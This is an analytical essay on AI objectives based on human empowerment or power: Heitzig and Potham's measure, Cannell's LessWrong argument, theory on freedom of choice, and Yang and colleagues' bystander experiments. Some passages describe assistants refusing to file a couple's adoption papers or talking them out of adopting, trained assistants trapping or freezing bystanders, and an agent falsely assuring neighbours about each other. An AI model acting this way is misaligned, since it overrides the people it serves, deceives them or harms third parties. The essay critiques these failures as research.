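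The model also treats the menu as one flat list. Suppose the agent instead sorts twenty options into four categories of five, and the person chooses a category and then an option. In the same model, with β = 3 and no discounting, they choose the right option about 67% of the time. The agent would therefore have a reason to organize its menus as well as limit them.

### When should it ask for confirmation?

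The same attention to mistakes can lead the agent to check an order before obeying it. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the agent to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time they speak. The agent first picks a number *k*. It commits to acting once the person has given an order and confirmed it *k* − 1 times. If any confirmation fails, they start again. Every answer takes one time step, so the person's capability for the task they want is:

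$$C=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}$$

The numerator is the discounted chance that the person answers correctly every time. The large bracket is the chance that their answers disagree and the round has to be repeated. With γ = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, the results are:

| *k* | Confirmations after the order | Eventual chance of the right task | Capability |
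|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.958 |
| 4 | 3 | 99.98% | 0.941 |

The best choice is *k* = 2, so the agent asks once and then obeys. A second confirmation would catch most of the remaining mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. The 2025 paper gives two confirmations as the best choice because its formula didn't discount the final, successful round.

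As a person makes more mistakes, the agent first asks for more confirmations, then for fewer. At an error rate of 1%, it obeys immediately, and at 30% it asks for two confirmations. At 48%, when the person's answers are nearly random, it asks for only one, because the person would often fail to confirm a correct order.

The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which is reasonable for slips of the finger. But someone who has misunderstood what A does will confirm it as often as the agent asks, and someone used to such questions may click "yes" without reading.

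The agent in this example also cares only about the person's power at the start. If it valued their later power too, it would ask more often, because a person's options stay open until they make an irreversible choice. Heitzig and Potham argue that the agent would obey eventually, since people can't reach a goal if the agent never carries out the order.

### Why would the agent commit itself in advance?

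A person can use an agent's help better if they know how it will respond. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a robot that can do task A or task B, and a person who wants one of them and has two buttons to press. The robot can do a task right away, wait for a button press without explaining the buttons, or label the buttons and commit to following the labels. For a person who reads labels perfectly, with ζ = 2, the results are:

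| What the robot does | Chance of getting A, for someone who wants A | Chance of getting B, for someone who wants B | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A right away | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Responds to unlabeled buttons | 50% | 50% | −1 bit |
| Labels the buttons and commits | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

Unlabeled buttons are worse than no buttons, even if the robot secretly plans a different response to each, because the person has to guess which one to press. Empowerment does not capture this, because button 1 always leads to A and button 2 to B, so the channel from presses to outcomes carries a full bit whether or not the person knows what each button does.

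Labels help only if people use them accurately enough. If the person presses the right button with probability *p*, their power is log₂(2*p*²), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds about 71%. If the robot expects the person to be right less often than that, it will pick a task itself and do it.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for a single, perfectly rational person. For an agent that fully maximizes the objective, no strategy is better than committing at the start to the plan it would have followed anyway. The commitment doesn't change the agent's behavior, but it lets the person plan around that behavior. The proof assumes that the person assigns some probability to every action the agent hasn't ruled out, and that none of the person's goals depend on whether the agent makes commitments.

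The earlier version used a harsher assumption, that people expect the worst from anything the agent hasn't ruled out. According to the 2025 paper, this assumption is meant to give the agent a reason to commit, not to be realistic.

A complicated plan is too long to explain, so the agent might have to sum up its possible behavior in a few labeled buttons. Heitzig and Potham sketch a way to choose them. The agent takes a list of possible goals, picks one at random for each button, and finds the best plan for it. It then assigns every goal on the list to the button whose plan serves it best, works out a new plan for each group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A household robot might end up with one button for meals and another for cleaning, without knowing what the people in the house want.

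All this requires binding commitments, which in the theory remove actions from those available to the agent. A real system that announces a plan can usually still do something else, so people would need some other reason to rely on the announcement.

### Maximizing softly

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle but important aspects of power. An agent that pushed the measure as high as possible might badly damage whatever it leaves out. They therefore propose *soft maximization*, in which the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

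$$\text{probability of action } a\ \propto\ 2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

*Q(a)* is the long-term human power, in bits, that the agent expects after action *a*. It combines individual power over time and across everyone affected. β_r sets how strongly the agent favors actions with higher *Q(a)*. In the 2025 experiment β_r was 5, so an action one bit better than another was 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to be chosen, and one only a tenth of a bit better was about 1.4 times as likely.

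This makes the agent nearly indifferent between actions with similar scores, which is sensible when small differences could easily be errors. But it gives little protection against large errors. If a flaw in the model makes a harmful action look 4 bits better than a harmless one, the agent is about a million times as likely to choose the harmful one.

The number of actions also matters. Suppose one action is a bit better than each of a hundred others. With β_r at 5, the agent picks the best action only about 24% of the time, because the others together outweigh it.

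Soft maximization also gives every available action some chance, including disastrous ones. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent collects switches, a growing share of which would destroy the world. A lower β_r makes the agent stop collecting sooner, because it expects to eventually flip a world-destroying one by mistake, but it also makes the agent more likely to keep collecting by mistake. The paper suggests that an agent could plan as if it were error-prone and then act with a higher β_r.

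The measure can also be used to limit an agent that has a different job, much like the penalties for reducing options. Heitzig and Potham describe a rule under which an agent helps its user but takes only actions that aren't expected to reduce total human power in the long run. They caution that some such limits could be impossible to satisfy.

### What the agent has to know

According to Heitzig's project description for AI Safety Camp, an online research program that ran from January to April 2026, the method requires the agent to have an accurate model of how the world changes and a very wide range of possible goals. The agent also needs estimates of how rationally people act, what their habits are and which social norms they follow.

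The agent's model of people has to cover goals they don't currently have. Heitzig and Potham suggest a simple model in which a person acts out of habit some of the time and otherwise chooses as the model of imperfect choice describes. The rationality parameter β can vary with the situation, which gives the agent a reason to bring about situations in which people think clearly.

The model also includes what people expect from one another. In one example from the 2025 paper, a robot drives on a street where everyone expects others to keep to the right. Collisions would reduce people's power, so the robot keeps right too, even without an explicit rule. An agent that maximized empowerment would have no comparable model of these expectations.

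Mistakes in the agent's model of people can leave them with less power. Suppose the agent believes that β is 5 when it is really 3. It offers 147 options and calculates that the person has 5.2 bits of power. In fact, the person finds the right option 12% of the time and has 1.1 bits, less than half of what they would have with 19 options. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could favor such errors, because overrating people's abilities makes them look more powerful. They warn of "wishful thinking" about human behavior and call for independent attempts to break the method.

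They hope that general data about human goals, such as what language models have learned, will be enough to draw up the list of possible goals. The agent would need no information about what a particular person might want. But they also suggest a compromise with goal inference, in which the agent gives more weight to goals the person seems likely to have. Designers could adjust how fast the agent updates those weights to get anything between an agent that ignores people's actual goals and an ordinary assistant.

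These estimates are hard to check because nobody can directly observe how a person would have fared with a different goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a partial check using records of real interactions. It requires knowing how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals an outcome satisfies on average. For example, if four goals are equally likely, people succeed 90% of the time, and each outcome satisfies one goal on average, then outcomes must carry at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits of information about people's goals. This figure doesn't measure people's power, and someone still has to record which goal each person was pursuing.

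### A key, a door and five runs

In the 2025 paper's one experiment, a simulated person in a small grid world wants to reach a green square behind a locked door. The robot doesn't know about the green square and treats every open square as a possible goal. In training, a program first learns how the person would head for each square, and the robot then learns its own behavior using a reward based on the person's power. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

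This shows that the training can work on one small map. It gives little evidence that the new measure is better than the old ones, because opening the door also increases empowerment and the number of squares the person can reach. The paper reports no comparison with a robot that maximizes either of those. The robot also had an unusually good model of the person, because the simulated person followed the same learned behavior the robot used to predict them. The test did not include menus, confirmations or commitments, where the theory differs most from empowerment.

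The experiment stored its estimates in tables, which is possible only in very small worlds. The paper describes a version with neural networks but reports no results from it. According to the paper, the first stage of training should work reliably, but the second is less certain to. The second stage is circular because the robot's reward depends on the person's power, which depends on what the robot will do. When states can recur, the equations can have several solutions.

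Heitzig's project at AI Safety Camp aimed to turn the design into software. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham still described scalable algorithms and tests of the approach as work for a companion paper. That November, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues published one-step simulations that didn't involve training an agent.

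## Should an agent keep open options that a person wants to close?

People often give up options on purpose. They marry, have children, spend their savings and make promises, and each choice rules out some futures. An agent that maximizes a person's influence over the future might obstruct such choices, which Myers and colleagues describe as perhaps the main risk of this objective. For example, a family that has a child can choose among far fewer vacation destinations, but nobody wants an assistant to obstruct the family for that reason.

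Suppose a couple can travel to any of sixteen places, and their assistant is handling the paperwork for an adoption. Only four of the places will remain practical once the child arrives. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, someone who can reach *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power. Counting parenthood as a goal, the couple can reach seventeen goals before the adoption and five afterward.

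| What the assistant does | Power this year | Power next year |
|---|---|---|
| Files the papers if asked | 4.09 bits | 2.32 bits if they adopt, 4.09 if they don't |
| Refuses to file | 4.00 bits | 4.00 bits |

If the assistant simply adds up the two years, refusing scores higher whenever the chance that the couple will adopt is above about 10%. Heitzig and Potham's formula instead gives extra weight to periods of low power. With its weights set to 1 and no discounting, the threshold falls to about 5%.

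The same thing happens with other irreversible choices. In a world without chance, anything a person can reach after a choice was already within reach before it, so the choice can only reduce their options. This includes goals that only parents can reach, such as teaching their child to ride a bicycle, because the couple could already reach them by adopting. If waiting has no drawbacks, the couple have the most options while they can still adopt but haven't. In practice, people get older and opportunities expire, which limits how long an agent gains by stalling.

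An assistant can be penalized for leaving people with fewer options than they would have if it did nothing. This penalty gives it no reason to stop a couple who can adopt a child without its help. But if the couple depends on the assistant to file the paperwork, filing it is penalized, because the assistant has then caused their loss of options.

### Does long-run empowerment cover what people value?

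Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, that such conflicts largely disappear over a long enough horizon. Cannell reasons that because humans reproduce decades after birth, much too late for a young brain to plan toward it, evolution gave them drives that build up power in the meantime. On this account, curiosity, the desire for status and much of what people find fun are ways of gaining power, and sex is the main exception. Cannell concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because it can empower people instead.

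The argument depends on a claim about planning:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\ \approx\ f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

*P* is a person's power in the world state *w_t*, *V* is how much they value that state, β is a discount rate, and *f* is a planner that finds the best course of action for a given total. Cannell claims that as β approaches 1, the best plan for gaining power becomes nearly the same as the best plan for getting what the person values. Cannell offers this as a sketch and accepts that it holds only for some values.

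Even a small difference between the two plans can matter a great deal. Suppose someone's savings grow by 5% a year for thirty years, and they value every dollar they spend equally. Their best plan is to save for 29 years and spend everything in the thirtieth. To keep the most money, they would save in the thirtieth year too, and so spend nothing.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner similarly objected that an AI whose only goal is for a person to be powerful will oppose their using that power, because using it leaves them with less. It would also benefit from turning them into someone who wants power for its own sake. The assistant in the adoption example has this incentive too. It scores highest, with 4.09 bits in both years, when the couple could adopt but never want to, so it would gain by talking them out of adopting.

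Cannell replied that an AI seeking to empower someone would also give them power over itself, and that a superhuman AI could do more for them by creating wealth than by changing their minds. Creating wealth may do more for them, but an AI could also talk a couple out of adopting, which could take just a few conversations.

A commenter called JenniferRM asked what an AI that maximizes a person's power would do if that person wanted to give it all up, and then extended the question to small reductions. Such an AI will resist any step below the maximum, even one the person chose. JenniferRM argued that if people have to negotiate with the AI to get something they might reasonably want, designers still need a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction. Cannell answered that no negotiation would be necessary because the AI aims to give people more choice, but this doesn't address the objection,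 which was about a person who wants less.

Heitzig and Potham's soft maximization would weaken the agent's resistance to small reductions in the person's options. Going from sixteen places to fifteen is a loss of only about 0.09 bits, so their agent would be nearly indifferent to the change, but it still wouldn't have a reason to do what the person asked.

Stephen Zhao gave more everyday examples in the same thread, such as tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Zhao also pointed to the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of letting the player land. Cannell blamed the hovering on the game's short horizon, arguing that if fuel were limited and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would also be the best way to preserve power. This is a good answer for the lander, because a pilot who keeps hovering will eventually crash.

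Cannell's answer about the submarine is less convincing. Cannell argues that the trip converts one kind of power into another, because it exchanges money for knowledge and a story that impresses friends. But if any sacrifice can count as a conversion, no example could contradict the theory. The theory would also need a couple's new standing as parents to offset twelve lost destinations in the calculation, and none of the formulas for measuring options guarantees that it would.

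Cannell accepted that some choices are exceptions, such as buying an expensive meal and eating it alone at home, and proposed learning people's values for the short term and relying on empowerment for the long term. Zhao doubted that anyone could choose the cutoff well, because a short horizon makes the agent shortsighted and a long one makes it hoard.

The exchange leaves Cannell with the more modest but plausible claim that keeping people healthy, informed and solvent is a good bet when nobody knows what they will want in thirty years. But having a child is a long-term commitment, and Cannell would rely on empowerment over the long term.

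### What makes an option worth keeping?

Economists studied the value of keeping options open long before anyone proposed it as an objective for AI. David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If they aren't sure what they will want, a longer menu can be better even though they will take only one item. Kreps proved that under a few consistency conditions, such a person ranks menus as if by this formula:

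$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s)$$

Each *s* is a possible future state of mind, and *U(x,s)* is how much item *x* would be worth in it. *U* already includes the chance of each state of mind. For each one, the person takes the value of the best item on menu *A*, then adds up these values.

Suppose there is a 70% chance the couple will want to go to the coast and a 30% chance they will want to go to the mountains. A trip to the place they want is worth 1, and a trip anywhere else is worth 0.

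| Destinations available | Value on Kreps's formula | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.7 | 0 bits |
| Coast and mountains | 1.0 | 1 bit |
| Coast, mountains and fourteen others | 1.0 | 4 bits |

The fourteen other places add 3 bits of empowerment but no value, since the couple would never pick them. An assistant that used Kreps's formula would let the couple give up those places, but it would have to know something about what they might want.

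Is there a way to measure freedom without knowing that? Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for comparing menus:

- Any two menus with only one item offer equal freedom, since neither leaves a choice.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which one offers more freedom.

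Each condition looks harmless, but together they require menus to be ranked by the number of items alone. For example, one menu might let a person see a doctor or visit a friend, while another offers a red pen or a blue pen. The first condition makes "doctor" alone equal to "red pen" alone. Adding "friend" to both makes "doctor or friend" equal to "red pen or friend". Likewise, "friend" alone equals "blue pen" alone, and adding "red pen" to both makes "red pen or friend" equal to "red pen or blue pen". So the doctor and the friend offer exactly as much freedom as the two pens, and less than the two pens plus a green one.

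This matters for AI because several measures of human options follow the same rule. When actions are reliable, empowerment ranks situations by the number of reachable states. Heitzig and Potham's measure also ranks situations by counting options when every goal is either certain or impossible, because their requirements for individual power then imply all three of Pattanaik and Xu's conditions.

Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend the counting rule. They doubted the third condition, because it ignores how similar the items are. If someone can already travel in a blue car, a red car adds less to their freedom than it would if they could otherwise travel only by train.

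The economist Amartya Sen objected to the first condition in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), arguing that three options a person finds dreadful can't offer as much freedom as three they find excellent. In his view, how much freedom people have depends partly on whether they have reason to value what they can choose. Heitzig and Potham cite Sen's work on capabilities as an inspiration, but their measure treats all goals alike, so it leaves out the judgment Sen thought necessary. Their practical reason is that an AI can read the structure of a situation from its world model more reliably than it can judge what the options mean to people. They also note that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities has proved difficult.

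Pattanaik and Xu later took a middle position in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998), where the value of a menu depends on what a reasonable person might prefer from it. Applying this measure doesn't require knowing what the particular person wants, but someone still has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

Every measure of options contains a judgment of this kind, although it may be hard to see.

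| Measure | What determines which options count |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | How finely designers describe the world |
| Effective empowerment | What the person already tends to do |
| Attainable utility, averaged over goals | The designers' list of goals |
| Individual power | The list of possible goals |

If designers treat every pen as the same goal, the doctor and the friend rank higher again, but only because the designers decided that a pen's color doesn't matter.

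### When is an extra option unwelcome?

Under Kreps's formula, adding an item to a menu never makes the menu worse. But people who keep cigarettes out of the house evidently prefer a smaller menu. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, 2001) develops a theory in which a smaller menu can be better because it spares the person a temptation. One of Cannell's commenters gave further reasons for limiting one's own power: someone might want others to have it, fear that it would corrupt them, or want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo.

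In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out that decisions take time and cause worry, and that a new option makes people responsible for not using it. Once a prenatal test exists, parents who decline it may have to answer for a condition that was previously just bad luck. They can't get back to their earlier situation by ignoring the test.

An assistant can create the same kind of pressure. Suppose it lets an employee on leave join any meeting from home. The employee can still do everything they could before. But their manager may start to expect them at meetings, and they will then need an excuse to stay away. An objective that counts possible actions counts only the added option. Heitzig and Potham's measure could also reflect the loss, if the agent's model includes the manager's reaction and the list of goals includes a month without work.

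Dworkin concluded that people value choice partly for what it brings them and partly because they want others to recognize them as capable of choosing. An assistant that refuses to file the couple's papers keeps twelve more destinations open to them, but it denies them that recognition by treating their decision as a mistake to prevent.

### Withholding dangerous options

The case for overruling someone is strongest when they might seriously hurt themselves. Heitzig and Potham expect that an agent that values people's future power would provide the means of self-harm only if it believed the person most probably wouldn't use them for that. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. The agent weighs the extra power the means provide now against the power the person could lose later.

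Suppose a motorcycle would raise the number of places someone can reach from sixteen to twenty, but a serious accident would leave them with one. If the agent adds up power this year and next, it provides the motorcycle as long as the chance of such an accident is below about 15%. With the formula that gives extra weight to low power, the limit is below 3%. When the designers choose a formula, they therefore set how much risk a person may take, and neither formula accounts for the rider's own view of the risk.

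In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin defined paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only their own good. An agent that declines to supply a motorcycle doesn't interfere much if the person can buy one elsewhere, but it does if it controls the supply or if every available assistant follows the same rule.

John Stuart Mill, who otherwise opposed paternalism, thought people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up all later freedom. From this, Dworkin drew the narrow principle that paternalism is justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. An agent that maximizes long-term options applies this principle as a general rule, to decisions about motorcycles and adoptions as well as slavery.

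Dworkin also argues that rational people might agree in advance to some interference with decisions that are dangerous and irreversible, that they make under great pressure, or whose risks they don't understand. Whoever interferes carries the burden of proof and must use the least restrictive method that works. For suicide, Dworkin considered an enforced waiting period.

These conditions separate cases that a measure of later options treats alike. A rider who doesn't know the brakes are faulty may have the same chance of an accident as one who has accepted the ordinary risks of riding. Telling the first rider about the brakes would be care and would restrict nothing, while keeping the motorcycle from the second would be paternalism. If the accident rates are equal, the agent's calculation gives it no reason to treat the two riders differently.

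Cannell took a stronger position on suicide, arguing that any fully aligned AI would prevent it. Cannell's example is Bob, who was happy until a tumor made him suicidal. The earlier Bob would want someone to intervene, and most people in such distress would choose relief from suffering over death, given the choice. That is a good reason to offer help and treatment when illness may be distorting someone's judgment, but it doesn't settle what an AI should do about a considered decision near the end of life. Another commenter replied that euthanasia is legal in several countries and can be the right choice in some situations.

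Heitzig and Potham's agent sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying, which resembles a short waiting period. This suits irreversible choices because it catches slips and then lets the person decide. But the agent's willingness to obey depends on the same calculation of power, so designers can't assume it will always carry out the person's decision.

### Letting learned goals decide

Heitzig and Potham's compromise with goal inference replaces the plain sum over goals with an average that the agent updates as it learns:

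$$I_t(s)=\log_2\sum_g P_t(g)\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

*P_t(g)* is the probability at time *t* that the person has goal *g*, and *C_g(s)* is their capability to reach it. When every goal is either certain to be reached or impossible to reach, the sum is Kreps's formula for someone who will turn out to want exactly one thing.

This changes the adoption example. Suppose filing completes the adoption at once, while any trip is a year away. With a discount rate of 0.9 a year and ζ = 2, a goal the couple have reached counts for 1 and a goal a year away counts for 0.81. If the assistant puts off filing for a year, every goal is a year away and the sum is 0.81. If it files now, the sum depends on *w*, the probability that the couple want to adopt:

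$$w+0.81\times\frac{1-w}{4}$$

The second term covers the four destinations that remain, out of sixteen equally likely ones. Filing now scores higher once *w* exceeds about 76%. An assistant that gave all seventeen goals equal odds would start with *w* at 6%, so it would wait at first, then file once the evidence had raised *w* past that threshold.

The assistant also has to allow for people changing their minds. Suppose its probabilities move a tenth of the way back toward equal odds in each year without new evidence. If *w* starts at 95%, it falls to 71% after three years, and the assistant would again prefer to wait. At a faster rate, people have to keep repeating what they want, while at a slower rate, the assistant holds them to goals they may have dropped.

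A confident assistant protects the remaining options very weakly. When *w* is 95%, losing the last four destinations along with the other twelve would lower the measure by less than 0.02 bits. If the assistant has misread the couple, they could lose all sixteen for the sake of something they never wanted. Learned weights therefore bring back the main weakness of goal inference, which measures of options were supposed to avoid. Designers could set a minimum weight for every goal, but they would have to choose both the minimum and the list of goals.

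Combining ordinary help with Heitzig and Potham's limit on reducing total human power guards better against misreading someone, because the limit is just as strict when the assistant is confident about the person's goal. But if only the couple's power counted, the limit would forbid the assistant to file the adoption papers, however sure it was that they wanted to adopt.

Zhao sketched a third possibility, in which an assistant normally preserves options but switches to helping with a specific goal when it detects that the person intends to commit. Zhao thought this would run into many of the usual problems of alignment. Detecting the intention is easier when the person can state it. The couple could tell the assistant to file the papers, and it could check once that they meant it. This works only if their instruction overrides the measure of options, so designers must put the person's right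 to decide into the objective separately.

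## What happens when one person's options come at another's expense?

In homes and hospitals, an assistant affects many people it doesn't serve. A robot that clears a corridor for a nurse by pushing a trolley in front of a patient's door gives the nurse more options and the patient fewer. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied this problem in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, using grid worlds with a user, an assistant that serves only the user, and a *bystander* who shares the space. Their 2026 revision of the paper is titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

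The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, whatever happens to the other. They can even stand on the same goal square, so the task doesn't make them rivals. But they can't walk through each other, and only the assistant can move the boxes.

### How an assistant traps a bystander

In one hand-designed grid, the user starts out trapped in a corner, and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to free the user by pushing a box into the hallway, which shuts the bystander in. The user would have been just as free if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. The assistant could pull the box back afterward, but it never does, because its objective doesn't include the bystander.

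Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, the variance stand-in from Du and colleagues, and the discrete and entropic choice measures from Franzmeyer and colleagues. All four assistants disempowered the bystander. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. So did the assistants without a body, which could move any box from a distance.

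In another grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did this more often as training went on. This is probably because the estimate of the user's influence assumes everyone else moves at random, so a bystander wandering nearby makes it harder to predict where the user will end up. Freezing the bystander removes that source of uncertainty.

The team then made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the goals and the key that each person had to collect first. The bystander lost influence in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into place. An assistant that ignores goals faces nearly the same puzzle in every version, though, because the walls, boxes and starting positions never changed.

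### How often do bystanders lose?

The revised paper tests a wider range of layouts. It measures the bystander's loss by comparison with an assistant that acts at random:

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{random}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

*J_B* is the total influence the bystander can expect over time, and π_A is the trained assistant's policy. If *D_B* is above zero, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. This test is lenient in one respect, because it compares the trained assistant with a random one, which also pushes boxes and sometimes blocks people by accident. A trained assistant could therefore pass even if the bystander would have been better off with no assistant.

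Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about actions that raise the user's influence and lower the bystander's. Closing off a passage is one such action if it helps the user and leaves the bystander with fewer places to go. Suppose a trained assistant takes three more of these actions than a random one would, and each lowers the bystander's influence by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses influence overall unless the other differences in the assistant's behavior restore at least 0.6 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often trained assistants will take these actions.

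The team tested this on 400 generated five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four conditions. They measured influence three steps ahead. For each first move a person could make, a program simulated many short futures in which everyone then moved at random, and calculated how much the first move revealed about where the person ended up.

| What the assistant maximizes | Grids where the bystander lost influence, across conditions | When the assistant could freeze the bystander |
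|---|---|---|
| User's empowerment | 27% to 56% | 27% |
| User's progress to their goal ("goal inference") | 49% to 96% | 96% |

The goal-inference assistant could see the user's goal, so wrong guesses can't explain its results. Knowing exactly what the user wants doesn't give an assistant any reason to avoid harming anyone else.

The freezing condition produced both the lowest rate and the highest, probably because the assistants benefit from a freeze in different situations. An assistant whose objective is the user's arrival benefits whenever the freeze keeps the bystander off the user's route, however far ahead. If the objective is the user's influence over the next three steps, the assistant benefits only when the bystander is close enough to get in the way. Freezing can also hinder the user, since a person standing still in a narrow passage blocks it.

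These percentages don't indicate how common such losses would be in a real hospital, because the program that generated the grids gave the user a lot to gain and the bystander a lot to lose. It put every user where boxes could trap them and kept the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm in their hand-designed grids depends on a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time. But hospitals and homes have many bottlenecks, including doors, elevators and bathrooms.

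### Helping both people at once

One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This worked better than the team expected. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, the joint objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's average reward also rose, but the user's was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only the user.

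Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the assistant is for. The 2025 version treats it as a failure to assist the user, while the revision adds that putting other people's freedom ahead of one person's task may be closer to what society wants. Users may also have reasons to accept it. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic user and researcher of assistive robots, who says patients won't use a device regularly unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier.

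The joint objective rewards the assistant for improving the bystander's position, which can draw it away from the user. Penalizing it only for reducing the bystander's options, compared with doing nothing, would avoid this. In the hallway, the user would lose nothing under such a penalty, since the assistant could still step aside to free them. Yang and colleagues suspect that such restrictions prevent harm only by making the assistant less useful. Their evidence is the assistant that couldn't pull boxes. That assistant had fewer abilities and still had no reason to avoid harming the bystander, so it is weak evidence about an assistant that keeps all its abilities and is penalized for harm.

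Both remedies require the assistant to know what every bystander can do. That is easy with one bystander in a 25-square grid but much harder in a waiting room.

### Adding up power across people

A plain sum of bits also permits very unequal results. Suppose the user can reach four goals with certainty and the bystander can reach two. The assistant can either open a small door for the user or give the user access to a much larger area by blocking the bystander in.

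| Action | User's goals | Bystander's goals | Sum of bits | Heitzig and Potham's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Open the small door | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Block the bystander in | 4,096 | 1 | 12 | 0.00 |

The plain sum favors blocking the bystander in. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that favors the small door:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

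*I_h* is the individual power of person *h*, in bits, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. In the simplest case, ξ is 1 and a person who can reach *k* goals with certainty adds 1/*k* to the sum. A person with two goals therefore adds 1/2, and a person with 4,096 adds almost nothing. The agent tries to keep this sum small, mainly by helping the people with the fewest options.

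Most of the requirements behind this formula are the same as those for individual power, but applied to people instead of goals. Another requirement is that adding someone with unlimited power should leave the total unchanged, whereas in a plain sum that person's power would outweigh everyone else's. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must also raise the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.

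*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* sets ξ to 1 and gives typical exchange rates between people's options. If one person's options fall from 16 to 15, it takes two extra options for someone else with 16 to make up for the loss, or five for someone who already has 32.

When an agent divides resources between two people, the formula usually favors equal shares. The exception is a resource that does little in small amounts. If half a dose of a drug does nothing and a full dose restores someone's mobility, the agent will give the whole dose to one person.

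Heitzig and Potham also expect the agent to be more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because it is averse to inequality. But they haven't analyzed people's power over one another, such as a landlord's power over a tenant. They also warn that the agent might mislead people about each other when that raises the total. For example, two neighbors might each save water only if they thought the other would, so the agent could gain by falsely assuring each that the other will. A possible remedy is to penalize the agent for any gap between what people believe about others' behavior and what the agent predicts.

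No experiment has tested the formula with several people. The 2025 training run had only one simulated person, so it involved no trade-offs between people's options.

### Protecting a person's last choice

Someone with 1 bit of power can choose between two outcomes, while someone with 0 bits has no choice. When ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other dropping to 0 bits. The sum starts at 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. After the drop, the person with 0 bits adds 1 and the other still adds more than zero, however powerful they become, so the sum rises above 1 and the total falls.

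The protection fails against two others. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 3/2. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to *x* bits, the new sum is:

$$1+2\times 2^{-x}$$

This is below 3/2 whenever *x* is more than 2 bits. So if two people go from two options to five, their gain outweighs the third person's loss of their last choice, since 1 + 2/5 is 1.4.

The more people benefit, the less each needs to gain for the total to rise. If they each start at 1 bit, a gain of a little over 0.15 bits each is enough with ten people, and about 0.0015 bits each is enough with a thousand. The beneficiaries need not be badly off. If more than 136 people go from sixteen options to seventeen, the total rises even though one person has lost their last choice.

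Heitzig and Potham prove a general rule. When everyone starts with 1 bit, a person's last choice is safe from any gains to *k* others as long as:

$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

Setting ξ to 2 protects it against three others, and setting ξ to 10 protects it against 1,023. Protecting it against eight billion requires a ξ of about 33. The paper acknowledges that an aversion to inequality this strong may look extreme, but defends it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

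At 33, the agent would give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power. If one person has 1 bit and eight billion others have 2 bits each, giving that person another tenth of a bit would reduce the sum almost as much as giving everyone else unlimited power. If nobody can help the worst-off person, that person's term dominates the sum, and the agent has little reason to prefer one outcome over another for anyone else.

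### When very many people count

Soft maximization, which makes the agent nearly indifferent between actions with similar scores, weakens the protection further. Suppose each of 1,000 people has 1 bit, and the agent can either leave everyone alone or take away one person's last choice for no benefit. With ξ at 1, taking the choice away raises the sum from 500 to 500.5, which lowers the total by only 0.0014 bits. If the agent considers only this moment and uses the strength of preference from the 2025 experiment, it takes the choice away about 49.9% of the time.

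Designers could make the agent favor higher scores more strongly as the population grows. But it would then also act on tiny errors in its estimates, which soft maximization is meant to prevent.

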